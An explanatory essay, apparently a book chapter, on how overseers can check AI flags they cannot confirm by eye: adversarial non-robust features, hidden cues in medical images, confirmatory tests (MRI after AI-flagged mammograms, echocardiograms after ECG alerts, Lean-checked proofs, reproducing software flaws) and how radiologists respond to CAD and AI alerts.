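The second network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly when the target classes were random. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. In another version, the target classes followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat", and accuracy was 43.7%. The lower figure is more telling because, under the fixed rule, a dog's visible features always go with the label "cat", so a network that relied on them would get ordinary dogs wrong. The network's correct answers must come from the invisible changes, which evidently contain something that real photographs of cats also contain.

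Ordinary photographs therefore have features that people cannot perceive and that predict what the photographs show. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the experiment cannot show whether these features come from the animals, the cameras or the way someone assembled the collection.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the second network could have learnt from the first through the labels. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, had it label all 50,000 training photographs, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels and original pixels. A new network trained only on these classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits gave pictures of clothes digit labels, such as 8 for a dress. A new network trained on those labelled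 pictures classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, which had itself learnt from correct labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the first network leaks the features it uses, which is their own claim. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs. A new network then picks up the same association, which helps with real frogs. If the first network's features did not predict the class of new photographs, copying them would not help.

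The reply works for the fixed-rule version, in which visible features point to the wrong class. Wallace's photographs keep visible cues such as green, so his result can be explained without invisible features. He does remove some of the mystery, though, because the second network learned indirectly from a teacher that had seen the correct labels. Visible features also explain part of the random-label result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, traced at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool only one network, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are just bugs.

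Later work has narrowed the claim without settling it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt images to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then trained networks on them by four different methods. On CIFAR-10, under whichever method did worst, networks reached 79% of their full-image accuracy with the robust images and 31% with the non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That conclusion goes a little far, because a feature that only one method can use may still predict the labels of new images. But the results are a reason for caution about a cue that only one kind of network finds.

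How networks store features may be part of the explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples at least partly to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the earlier account. In toy models, training a network to resist adversarial changes makes it drop exactly the non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store.

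### When the instrument creates the cue

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that some of the invisible features may be artefacts, whereas much of this debate treated them as either real patterns or noise. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light source is and how bright it is, although there was no glowing disc in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. During his time in Germany, the aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

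People can use an artefact safely once they know what causes it. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it moves away because of the train's motion, though a naive listener might conclude that the horn itself changes its note. Because people understand this Doppler effect, they can use the same kind of shift in weather radar to measure how fast rain is moving.

The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum overshoots the new level by about 9% of the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but misrepresents how high the signal goes. In a recording of the heart's electrical activity, it could help someone time the beats but mislead someone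 measuring the voltage.

Buckner connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman invented the word "grue", which roughly means green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two predict different colours for later emeralds. An aid's track record has the same weakness, because every case so far fits both "this cue marks tumours" and "this cue marks tumours until the hospital replaces its scanner".

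W. V. Quine answered Goodman that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities worth tracking, which gives some reason to trust green over grue. A cue that people can't perceive lacks that support. It may still be real, because evolution did not prepare people for every task. Some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Buckner therefore recommends finding out where such cues come from before dismissing or relying on them. A hospital that traces a cue to its scanner's sharpening software knows to retest the aid when the manufacturer changes that software.

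### Cues in medical images

A photograph of the retina can reveal a person's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018), a Google-led team trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, both in 12,026 mostly white British volunteers and in 999 mostly Hispanic American patients. None of these people were in the training data, but that data came from the same two sources, so the networks were not tested at a new site.

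The team also made maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. Ophthalmologists who reviewed them found that the maps for predicting sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The maps came from smaller, weaker networks than the ones that reached 0.97, so they are only indirect evidence of what those networks used.

In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Since then the evidence has improved. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites a second deep-learning result, with an AUC of 0.93. It also reports that a simple statistical model reached about 0.78 in young adults using measurable features, such as the angles of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc. On average, women's discs were more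 oval. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, from 2025, extends the prediction to people with diabetic eye disease and notes that ophthalmologists do no better than chance. The cue therefore seems to be at least partly real, and people might learn to see it. Much of the networks' accuracy remains unexplained, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the specific features as elusive.

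For cancer, the location of a mark gives some information about what the aid is responding to. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) covers 128 cancers at a hospital in Seoul for which a breast radiologist had found no visible evidence on the mammogram. A commercial aid scored 49 of them as positive and marked the right place in 40, or 31% of the 128. One of the researchers works for Lunit, which makes the aid. Every woman in the study had cancer, so it gives no false-alarm rate for healthy women.

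The 40 correct locations are evidence against a shortcut based only on who had the scan or where it was done, because such a shortcut would not locate the tumour. But a marker on the skin could also lead the aid to the right place. Nineteen of the 40 women had a lump that could be felt, and staff often tape a small marker to the skin over a lump before the X-ray. In one case illustrated by Kim and colleagues, both the marker and the tumour were in the upper outer part of the right breast, and the aid marked that area with a score of 94.7. In two other illustrated cases, the marker was at the armpit and the aid correctly marked the breast. The other 21 women had no symptoms, so markers cannot explain most of the result. Faulty brightness settings, an image artefact, caused two of the nine marks in the wrong place.

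Patients' self-reported race is a more troubling case, because most radiologists believe that they cannot identify it from an image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks that predicted it with an AUC of 0.91–0.99 from X-rays, 0.87–0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms. They tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together 0.65. Race is a social category without an anatomical definition, so the networks must be using features that correlate with it, which the researchers could not identify. If a diagnostic aid used the same information and misdiagnosed Black patients more often, a radiologist looking at the image would have no way to notice.

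### Telling the three apart

Several tests help to separate signals, artefacts and shortcuts. The table gives the usual results of five of them.

| Test | Signal | Artefact | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hospital, same equipment | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy usually falls |
| Same patients, different equipment | Accuracy holds if image quality does | Accuracy usually falls | Depends on whether the shortcut involves the equipment |
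| Remove the suspected by-product or marker | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Control task, such as identifying the scanner from healthy people's scores | Fails | May succeed | May succeed |
| Look for an explanation | Leads to the disease or the body | Leads to the instrument or processing | Leads to how someone collected the data |

Results from a new site can mislead in two ways. Accuracy can fall because the new patients have milder disease, even when the cue is a signal. Accuracy can also hold up when the cue is a shortcut. If hospitals everywhere use portable machines to X-ray their sickest patients in bed, an aid that recognises portable machines will look accurate at all of them. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the race study, tested chest X-ray networks on collections from other institutions, and the AUC for Black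 patients stayed at 0.96–0.98. For chest CT, it fell from 0.96 to 0.87 at one outside institution and 0.90 at another. The X-ray networks are evidently not relying on a local habit of one hospital, but they could still be using a pattern that American hospitals share.

Scanning the same patients on different equipment is more informative, but few hospitals can scan everyone twice. Gichoya and colleagues instead trained networks on images from a single hospital and a single type of equipment. These networks still predicted race, so differences in equipment cannot be the whole explanation.

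Removing a suspected cue is often easier than testing at a new site. Researchers could digitally erase the skin markers from the Seoul mammograms and score them again. Gichoya and colleagues removed bone density information from chest X-rays, and the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough for nearly the same performance. These results rule out a single label in one corner, but many faint correlates acting together remain a possible partial explanation, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge.

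Researchers can also vary how strongly a suspected cue correlates with the answer. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) did this with ultrasound videos of the heart in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They built training sets of equal size and varied the proportions of men and women among White and non-White patients. With equal proportions in both groups, the AUC for predicting race was 0.57. This AUC rose towards 0.84, about the same as for predicting sex, as they moved towards a set in which all the White patients were men and all the others were women. When they varied the racial mix instead, the AUC for predicting sex stayed between 0.81 and 0.83.

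This is good evidence that the networks recognised sex from a signal, which fits the known differences between men's and women's hearts, and that much of their success with race came from a shortcut. It doesn't settle the X-ray case, because race prediction from heart ultrasound was weak to begin with, and Duffy and colleagues say they cannot extend their conclusion to other kinds of imaging.

A control task checks whether the aid can predict something the supposed signal should not reveal. If an aid detects early pancreatic cancer, its scores for healthy people should not show which scanner took the images. A pneumonia aid should do badly when someone blacks out the lungs and leaves only the edges of the X-ray. If it still does well, it is using something other than the lungs.

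Banerjee and colleagues ran a related check on a network they had trained to find disease on chest X-rays. They froze the network, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86, so the network's internal features contained information about race that nobody had trained it to find. That does not prove that its diagnoses depended on this information. To test that, researchers would have to remove the information and see whether the diagnoses changed.

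When nobody knows what to remove, Buckner suggests triangulation, which means applying several methods to the same data. A feature that all of them find is less likely to be an artefact of one method. The check is weaker if the methods are all similar networks. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data tend to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why an adversarial example for one network often works on another. A second AI that agrees with the first may therefore be responding to the same artefact.

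Intervening on the cue gives stronger evidence. Medicine that stopped Buckner's migraine aura would leave the forest unchanged, which shows that the aura came from him. For a scanner, engineers can image a plastic model of a breast with and without an artificial lump, then change the processing software. A cue that appears only with the lump, in every version of the software, is probably a signal, while one that appears or disappears when the software changes is an artefact. A plastic model is much simpler than living tissue, so the aid still needs testing on patients.

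A hospital can benefit from an aid without knowing what cue it uses. Trials of AI that reads heart tracings (ECGs) have shown that flags can be tested by their results, but a trial covers only the equipment and patients it included. A physical or biological explanation of the cue lets a hospital predict which changes will stop the cue from working. Without that explanation, the hospital has to retest the aid after every new scanner, software update or change in who gets scanned.

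## Confirming a flag by another route

A different kind of test may settle a flag when a second look at the same material cannot. If an AI flags a mammogram that looks normal, an MRI scan may reveal a tumour even if nobody works out what the AI detected. The overseer then only has to decide whether the flag justifies a test.

### An MRI scan after a normal mammogram

Researchers at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm tried this in a randomised trial called ScreenTrustMRI, whose interim results appear in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. They ran an AI tool on the mammograms of 59,354 women. A woman was eligible for the trial if radiologists had cleared her but her AI score was in the top 6.9%. The hospital invited 3,821 of these women, and 1,315 (34%) accepted. The researchers randomly assigned 663 of them to have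 an MRI scan and the rest to have none. Of the 663, 559 had the scan.

Doctors diagnosed cancer in 36 of the 559, or 64.4 per 1,000 scans (95% confidence interval 46.8 to 88.1). In DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, the rate was 16.5 per 1,000. Dense tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram, so density is the traditional basis for choosing whom to scan. The AI chose mostly different women, since only 682 of the 4,103 with a top score were in the highest of the four standard density categories.

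The MRI scan was only a step towards a diagnosis. Radiologists saw something that needed follow-up in 95 of the 559 scans. A flagged woman's chance of a cancer diagnosis was 6.4% before the scan and 38% after a scan with a finding. Doctors took biopsies from 71 of the 95 women to determine whether they had cancer. For the other 24, the MRI finding was a new flag that doctors could not confirm, because they could not find the suspicious spot again on ultrasound. They planned more MRI scans for these women over the following two years.

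The AI score is the average of three models' scores. One model estimates a woman's underlying risk of breast cancer, another estimates how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and the third looks for signs of cancer in the image. In 16 of the 36 women with cancer, the risk score or the hiding score was higher than the score for signs of cancer. For some of these women, the flag may have meant mainly that a mammogram was a poor test for them. A radiologist checking the flag might find nothing because the image showed no sign of cancer, but an MRI scan would still be useful.

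These results have several limits. Doctors found no cancer in 94% of the women they scanned. Two thirds of the invited women did not take part, and those who did may have been at higher risk. The researchers built the tool and have applied for a patent on it. They tested it on one manufacturer's mammography machines. The comparison with DENSE is between different countries and groups of women. A first round of MRI also finds tumours that have accumulated over years, so later rounds should find fewer.

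It is also unclear how much the women benefited. Of the 36 women, 31 had invasive cancer. Their invasive tumours had a median size of 13 mm, compared with averages of 15.8 mm for tumours found by mammography and 19.6 mm for interval cancers at a similar centre nearby. Early detection probably helped some of the women, but some of the tumours might never have caused trouble. The trial's main outcome addresses this by comparing how many advanced cancers appear in the two randomised groups within 27 months. That comparison was still pending in January 2025, according to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* (Strand, 2025), a review by one of the trial's researchers. The last woman's follow-up was due to end in August 2025.

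### An ultrasound scan after a heart alert

An electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap test that doctors order for many reasons, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It does not directly show the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low ejection fraction is treatable but may cause no symptoms at first. AI models can estimate the ejection fraction from an ECG, and doctors can then measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

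*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports EAGLE, an American trial that randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive the AI's results or to work as usual. Clinicians received an email about each flagged patient suggesting that they consider an echocardiogram, and another email if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason (*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*). Among the 22,641 patients, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of those whose teams received the AI's results and 1.6% of the others (Sau and Ng, 2023, *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*). The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.01 to 1.61, so the true effect could be very small.

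*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar alert at a Taiwanese hospital on 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. Within 30 days, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients in the alert group and 1.1% of the others.

The table covers only patients the AI flagged. The AI also flagged patients in the groups without alerts, but their doctors received no warning. The EAGLE figures for echocardiograms come from *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024).

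| Flagged patients only | EAGLE, alert | EAGLE, no alert | Taiwan, alert | Taiwan, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 692 | 664 | 629 | 583 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| Share of those scans that found a low ejection fraction | about 22% | about 22% | 34.2% | 20.2% |

The last row includes only ejection fractions of 40% or less for EAGLE but anything up to 50% for the Taiwanese trial, so its figures are not comparable between the two trials.

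In EAGLE, doctors who received alerts scanned more of the flagged patients, and their scans found a weak heart about as often as scans in the group without alerts. Per 1,000 flagged patients, the alerts led to about 115 extra echocardiograms and 28 extra diagnoses, so roughly one in four of the extra scans found a weak heart. Doctors would not have scanned these patients without the alert, so their lack of suspicion was apparently poor evidence that a flagged patient's heart was healthy. The one-in-four estimate is rough because it depends on a difference of about 20 diagnoses between the two groups.

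The Taiwanese result is harder to explain because doctors who received the alert scanned a slightly smaller share of the flagged patients but found many more weak hearts. Every flagged patient had the same warning, so the warning alone could not help a doctor choose among them. Consultations with cardiologists may explain the result, since doctors consulted them about 29.3% of flagged patients in the alert group and 23.5% in the other. This explanation is tentative because Tsai and colleagues decided to compare consultations only after noticing the odd pattern in the scans.

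The Taiwanese alert did not reduce deaths within 30 days. In that time, 4.3% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.5% of the others, and the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 1.00. This is weak evidence against the alert, because drugs that slow heart failure over years can't be expected to do much in 30 days. Still, confirming a flag does not necessarily help the patient.

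A second test also helps only those who take it. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial that used a machine-learning model to choose people to test for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors diagnosed this or a related condition in 5.63% of the high-risk patients in the screening group and 4.93% of those under routine care, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the patients who took the test, the figure was 9.41%, but this cannot fairly be compared with the 4.93% because people who agree to a test may differ from those who decline.

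### A warning that no single test can confirm

Some flags predict an event without naming a disease. No test can confirm in advance, for example, that a patient will die within 90 days. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert of this kind in Taiwan, with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. An AI model estimated each patient's risk of death from the ECG. For a random half of the patients, the physician received a warning if the score was above the 95th percentile of a reference population. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others (hazard ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

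Almost all of the difference in deaths was among patients with high scores. *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, an earlier summary of the same trial by Lin, Lin and Liu, reports that 16.0% of the 709 flagged patients in the alert group died, compared with 23.0% of the 688 in the other group. That is about one fewer death for every 14 flagged patients.

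Lead researcher Chin Lin said that nobody knew what doctors should do after the alert, so the team asked them to take it seriously and choose the care themselves (Merschel, 2023, *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*). Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care, more treatment for irregular heart rhythms, more echocardiograms and more tests of their electrolytes (salts in the blood that affect the heartbeat). The alert typically led to a transfer to intensive care (Topol, *When medical AI is lifesaving*). The doctors could not confirm the prediction, but they could look for treatable problems and watch the patient more closely.

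It is unclear why this saved lives. Among flagged patients, 0.2% of those in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of those in the group without alerts. That difference accounts for about 2 of the 7 percentage points by which total deaths fell, so most of the avoided deaths had other causes. In the group without alerts, a high score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis. The model seems to detect that a patient is seriously ill without indicating what is wrong.

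Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told Merschel that the extra attention might explain the benefit better than the AI's predictions, since patients tend to do better when doctors watch and test them closely. He may be right, but the attention still had to go to patients at high risk. Without alerts, 23% of the flagged patients died, compared with about 2.5% of the unflagged ones. Extra care for patients picked at random would have had far fewer deaths to prevent. A further trial could measure how much the choice of patients matters by asking doctors to re-examine some randomly chosen patients as well as the flagged ones.

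Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of AI aids in clinical use. They found consistent improvements in how doctors delivered care but limited evidence that patients benefited. They also caution that the effect on deaths in the Taiwanese trial was concentrated in a high-risk subgroup that the algorithm had defined. This objection seems weak, because a real effect should appear in the only patients who triggered warnings. Better reasons for caution are that the confidence interval for all patients only narrowly excludes no effect, that several of the trial's researchers may profit from sales of the algorithm, and that the same physicians had patients in both groups. If intensive-care beds were scarce, some flagged patients may have received beds that would otherwise have gone to patients without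 alerts.

When an overseer can't confirm a flag, the trial supports taking steps that are useful whatever the cause and that do little harm if the flag is false. It doesn't support drastic treatment for one suspected disease. Sau and Ng similarly expect most ECG flags to need a confirmatory test before any major change in treatment. They mention one possible exception, giving blood thinners to people with a very high predicted risk of atrial fibrillation, but only if trials show that this helps.

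### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can carry out the second test. Suppose an AI writes a 60-page proof that no available mathematician can follow. A person or another program can translate the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof into the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a relatively small program, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, a mathematician can rely on it without understanding the argument or trusting its author.

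The kernel can only check the formal statement it receives. Someone still has to check that it means what the mathematicians intended, and ordinary-looking notation can mislead them. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean's main mathematical library also defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, because having a value for every division is convenient. A theorem involving division may therefore cover cases that a textbook would exclude, and may hold in those cases for a trivial reason.

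An impossible assumption is more dangerous. Suppose a formal theorem begins by assuming that n is an even prime number greater than 2. No such number exists, so any claim about n has a valid proof, including that n equals n + 1, and the kernel would correctly accept it. In a real theorem, the contradiction could be spread over several technical conditions, where a reader might easily miss it.

Lean also lets authors leave a gap in a proof and mark it with the word "sorry". It warns when they do, and it can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem, so these gaps are easy to catch. Checking the definitions takes longer. The statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, but a statement in an advanced field may depend on a long chain of definitions. Definitions from a shared library are safer than ones an AI wrote for the proof, because many people have already used them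 to prove familiar results.

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. As The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI warns that the results without a formal version could contain errors. For a paper with a complete Lean proof, a specialist can concentrate on the statement and the definitions. For the others, someone has to follow the argument itself. If that took two weeks per paper, a hundred papers would take one specialist about four years. A missing Lean proof isn't evidence that a result is wrong, since the definitions the proof needs may not exist in Lean yet.

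### Reproducing a software flaw

A programmer can often check a reported software flaw by running the program. Suppose an AI reports that a file makes a program write data outside the memory reserved for it, which an attacker might exploit. The programmer who maintains it reads the code and sees nothing wrong, but can still open the file in a version of the program with a built-in memory checker, which halts the program at the first illegal write. If it halts, the error is real, and the checker shows where it happened.

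If nothing happens, the maintainer learns less, because the flaw may appear only on a different operating system or when two events happen at exactly the right moment. A successful test can also prove less than the report claims. For example, a test program might cause a crash by passing an internal function a value that the real program never would, so an attacker could not cause the same crash. As with a formal proof, a person has to judge whether the test confirms the claim that matters.

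These checks usually take up the time of someone other than the person who sent the report. The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of the reports received by July of that year had described genuine vulnerabilities, and that about 20% looked like worthless AI output. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. If they averaged an hour each, the team spent about 70 hours for every genuine vulnerability.

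AI tools can also find real errors in curl. In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of suspected bugs from AI-based code analysers, which led to dozens of fixes. But a false report can look as convincing as a true one until someone tests it. In January 2026, Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying rewards at the end of that month to remove the incentive for careless reports.

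A project can also require every report to include an input that triggers the flaw. The sender then has to run the test before taking up anyone else's time, and the maintainers can repeat it in minutes. But this rule would exclude some reports of real flaws that are hard to reproduce, so a project could make exceptions for people whose earlier reports have proved correct.

### When a second test is worth its price

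Suppose an overseer will act on a flag only if a second test is positive. As before, p is the chance that the flag is true, B the benefit of acting on a true one and C the cost of acting on a false one. Let K be the cost of the test. Testing is then better than ignoring the flag when

p × sensitivity × B > K + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × C

Sensitivity and specificity here refer to the second test. The left side is the expected benefit from the true cases the second test catches. The right side is the price of that test plus the expected harm from its false alarms.

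If B and C are both 100 for an operation, the flag needs a 50% chance of being true to justify operating without a test. A test that costs 1 and has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity lowers that threshold to 11%. Above 89%, operating at once is better, because the test would wrongly stop too many useful operations.

The required chance falls further if a positive result leads to another test before any operation. If a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary biopsy, C might be 5, and the second test becomes worthwhile at about a 1.7% chance of cancer. The numbers are invented, but they show why it can make sense to scan women with a 6.4% chance of cancer when a biopsy comes before any treatment.

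The ScreenTrustMRI researchers made a simpler comparison, assuming that one MRI scan costs as much as ten mammograms. Ordinary screening in Sweden finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, or one per 200. MRI found 64.4 cancers per 1,000 scans, or one per 15.5 scans, which cost as much as 155 mammograms. At the DENSE rate, finding one cancer would cost as much as about 600 mammograms. Using AI to choose the women therefore makes MRI roughly as economical as ordinary screening, although this leaves out biopsies and repeat scans. MRI breaks even at 50 cancers per 1,000 scans, which is within the trial's confidence interval, and later rounds may well find fewer than that.

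For EAGLE, Thao and colleagues put the price of an echocardiogram at $1,801. At that price, scans in the alert group cost about $7,900 for each flagged patient with a confirmed low ejection fraction. Among unflagged patients, they cost about $141,000 per confirmed case, though doctors ordered many of those scans for other reasons.

The flags also cost money. Thao and colleagues assumed that the AI adds $50 to every ECG. At that price, the hospitals would pay roughly $20,000 in AI fees for each additional diagnosis, compared with about $7,000 for the additional echocardiograms. The AI fees are higher because they apply to every ECG, while only a few patients get an additional echocardiogram.

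Thao and colleagues estimate that, over a lifetime, the programme costs $27,858 for each additional year of healthy life, well below the $100,000 they treat as acceptable. For outpatients alone, the figure is $1,651. One assumption probably makes the programme look more cost-effective than it is. Their model assumes that 33.8% of flagged patients who never had an echocardiogram have a low ejection fraction, but only about 22% of the flagged patients who were scanned had one. Doctors presumably scanned the more worrying patients first, so the share among unscanned patients is likely to be even lower. The assumption adds more missed cases to the group without alerts, because more of its flagged patients went without a scan.

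A cheaper test than MRI may help confirm a flag. Strand lists several possible responses to a high AI score after a normal mammogram, including a second reading of the image, an ultrasound scan and a mammogram with a contrast agent. In hindsight, some of the 36 women with cancer in ScreenTrustMRI had subtle signs on their mammograms, and the researchers planned to test whether radiologists would have recalled these women. A second reading is a sensible first step because it takes only minutes, but a radiologist who again sees nothing has little reason to cancel the MRI scan.

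A clear MRI scan is a much better reason to stop. If MRI detects 90% of the cancers in women like those in the trial, it found 36 and missed about 4. A woman whose scan looked clear would then have a chance of cancer below 1%, and her doctor could reasonably set the flag aside.

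## How people respond to flags they cannot confirm

A second test can settle a flag only if someone orders it. People sometimes dismiss a flag that is right (under-reliance) and sometimes follow one that is wrong (over-reliance). Both terms judge a decision by how the case turned out, which can be unfair when the target is rare. Most of the worthwhile scans in the screening example found nothing, and a doctor who orders one has done nothing wrong. The mistake is to follow flags more or less often than their chance of being right justifies.

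The same people dismiss some correct flags and accept some false ones. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers looked for lung nodules on chest X-rays with software that marked possible ones. Between them, they dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks and accepted 16 false ones. In 25 of the 32 dismissals, the nodule was faint or very faint.

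### The first mammography software

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms in 1998. By 2016, more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography used CAD, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022). Radiologists had to read the images first and then look at the spots the software had marked.

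*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test of detection software on 120 earlier mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had interval cancers. The software made 340 marks, almost three per woman, including at least one on 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer. With its help, 19 radiologists identified the cancers in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%. A review, *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. They were usually right to reject them, because so many of the marks were false.

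The danger is that radiologists dismiss correct marks along with the rest. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, tested this with 300 mammograms, including 66 with cancers that radiologists had missed in ordinary practice. The software helped radiologists find some of these cancers, but they ignored more than two thirds of its prompts. According to *AJR*, Health Imaging's news report on the experiment, earlier studies had shown that CAD could mark cancers radiologists had missed, but not that radiologists would recognise a correct mark when they saw it.

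In everyday use, computer-aided detection (CAD) made no measurable difference to accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. The 271 radiologists worked at 66 American facilities. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports that sensitivity and specificity were no different with CAD, though radiologists using it found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

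Even a comparison this large could miss a small benefit. Nishikawa points out in AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* that only about 5 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, and that CAD can help only with the cancers radiologists miss. At 5 in 1,000, the group without CAD had roughly 650 cancers, so the comparison could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points in sensitivity. But a large benefit is hard to reconcile with the result, and most American clinics had adopted the software by then.

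### Screening with current AI

Newer systems raise far fewer flags. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme, in which the AI flagged about 1.5% of mammograms as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read the mammogram without seeing any marks. If the radiologist called a flagged mammogram normal, the software showed an alert and the suspicious area, and the radiologist could keep or change the verdict.

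| What happened to the alerts | Number | Share of alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to a radiologist who had seen nothing suspicious | 2,233 | 100% |
| Accepted by the radiologist | 1,077 | 48% |
| Accepted, and the woman was recalled | 541 | 24% |
| Accepted, and the woman had cancer | 204 | 9% |

Radiologists changed their minds about half the time, far more often than the 2.6% in the older study of CAD. Accepting an alert was also a small step, because it sent the case to a group of radiologists who decided whether to recall the woman. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

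Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts, which remained unconfirmed after a second look, were correct. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out with two to three years of follow-up. If 2% of them were cancers, radiologists passed over 23. Recalling all of these women would have added at most 10% to the AI group's recalls, which might be justified to find 23 cancers but not to find two.

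The software also tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal, and radiologists sometimes overruled those tags too. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had been tagged normal, and 20 of these women (about 1%) had cancer. Relying on the tag alone would have missed those 20 cancers.

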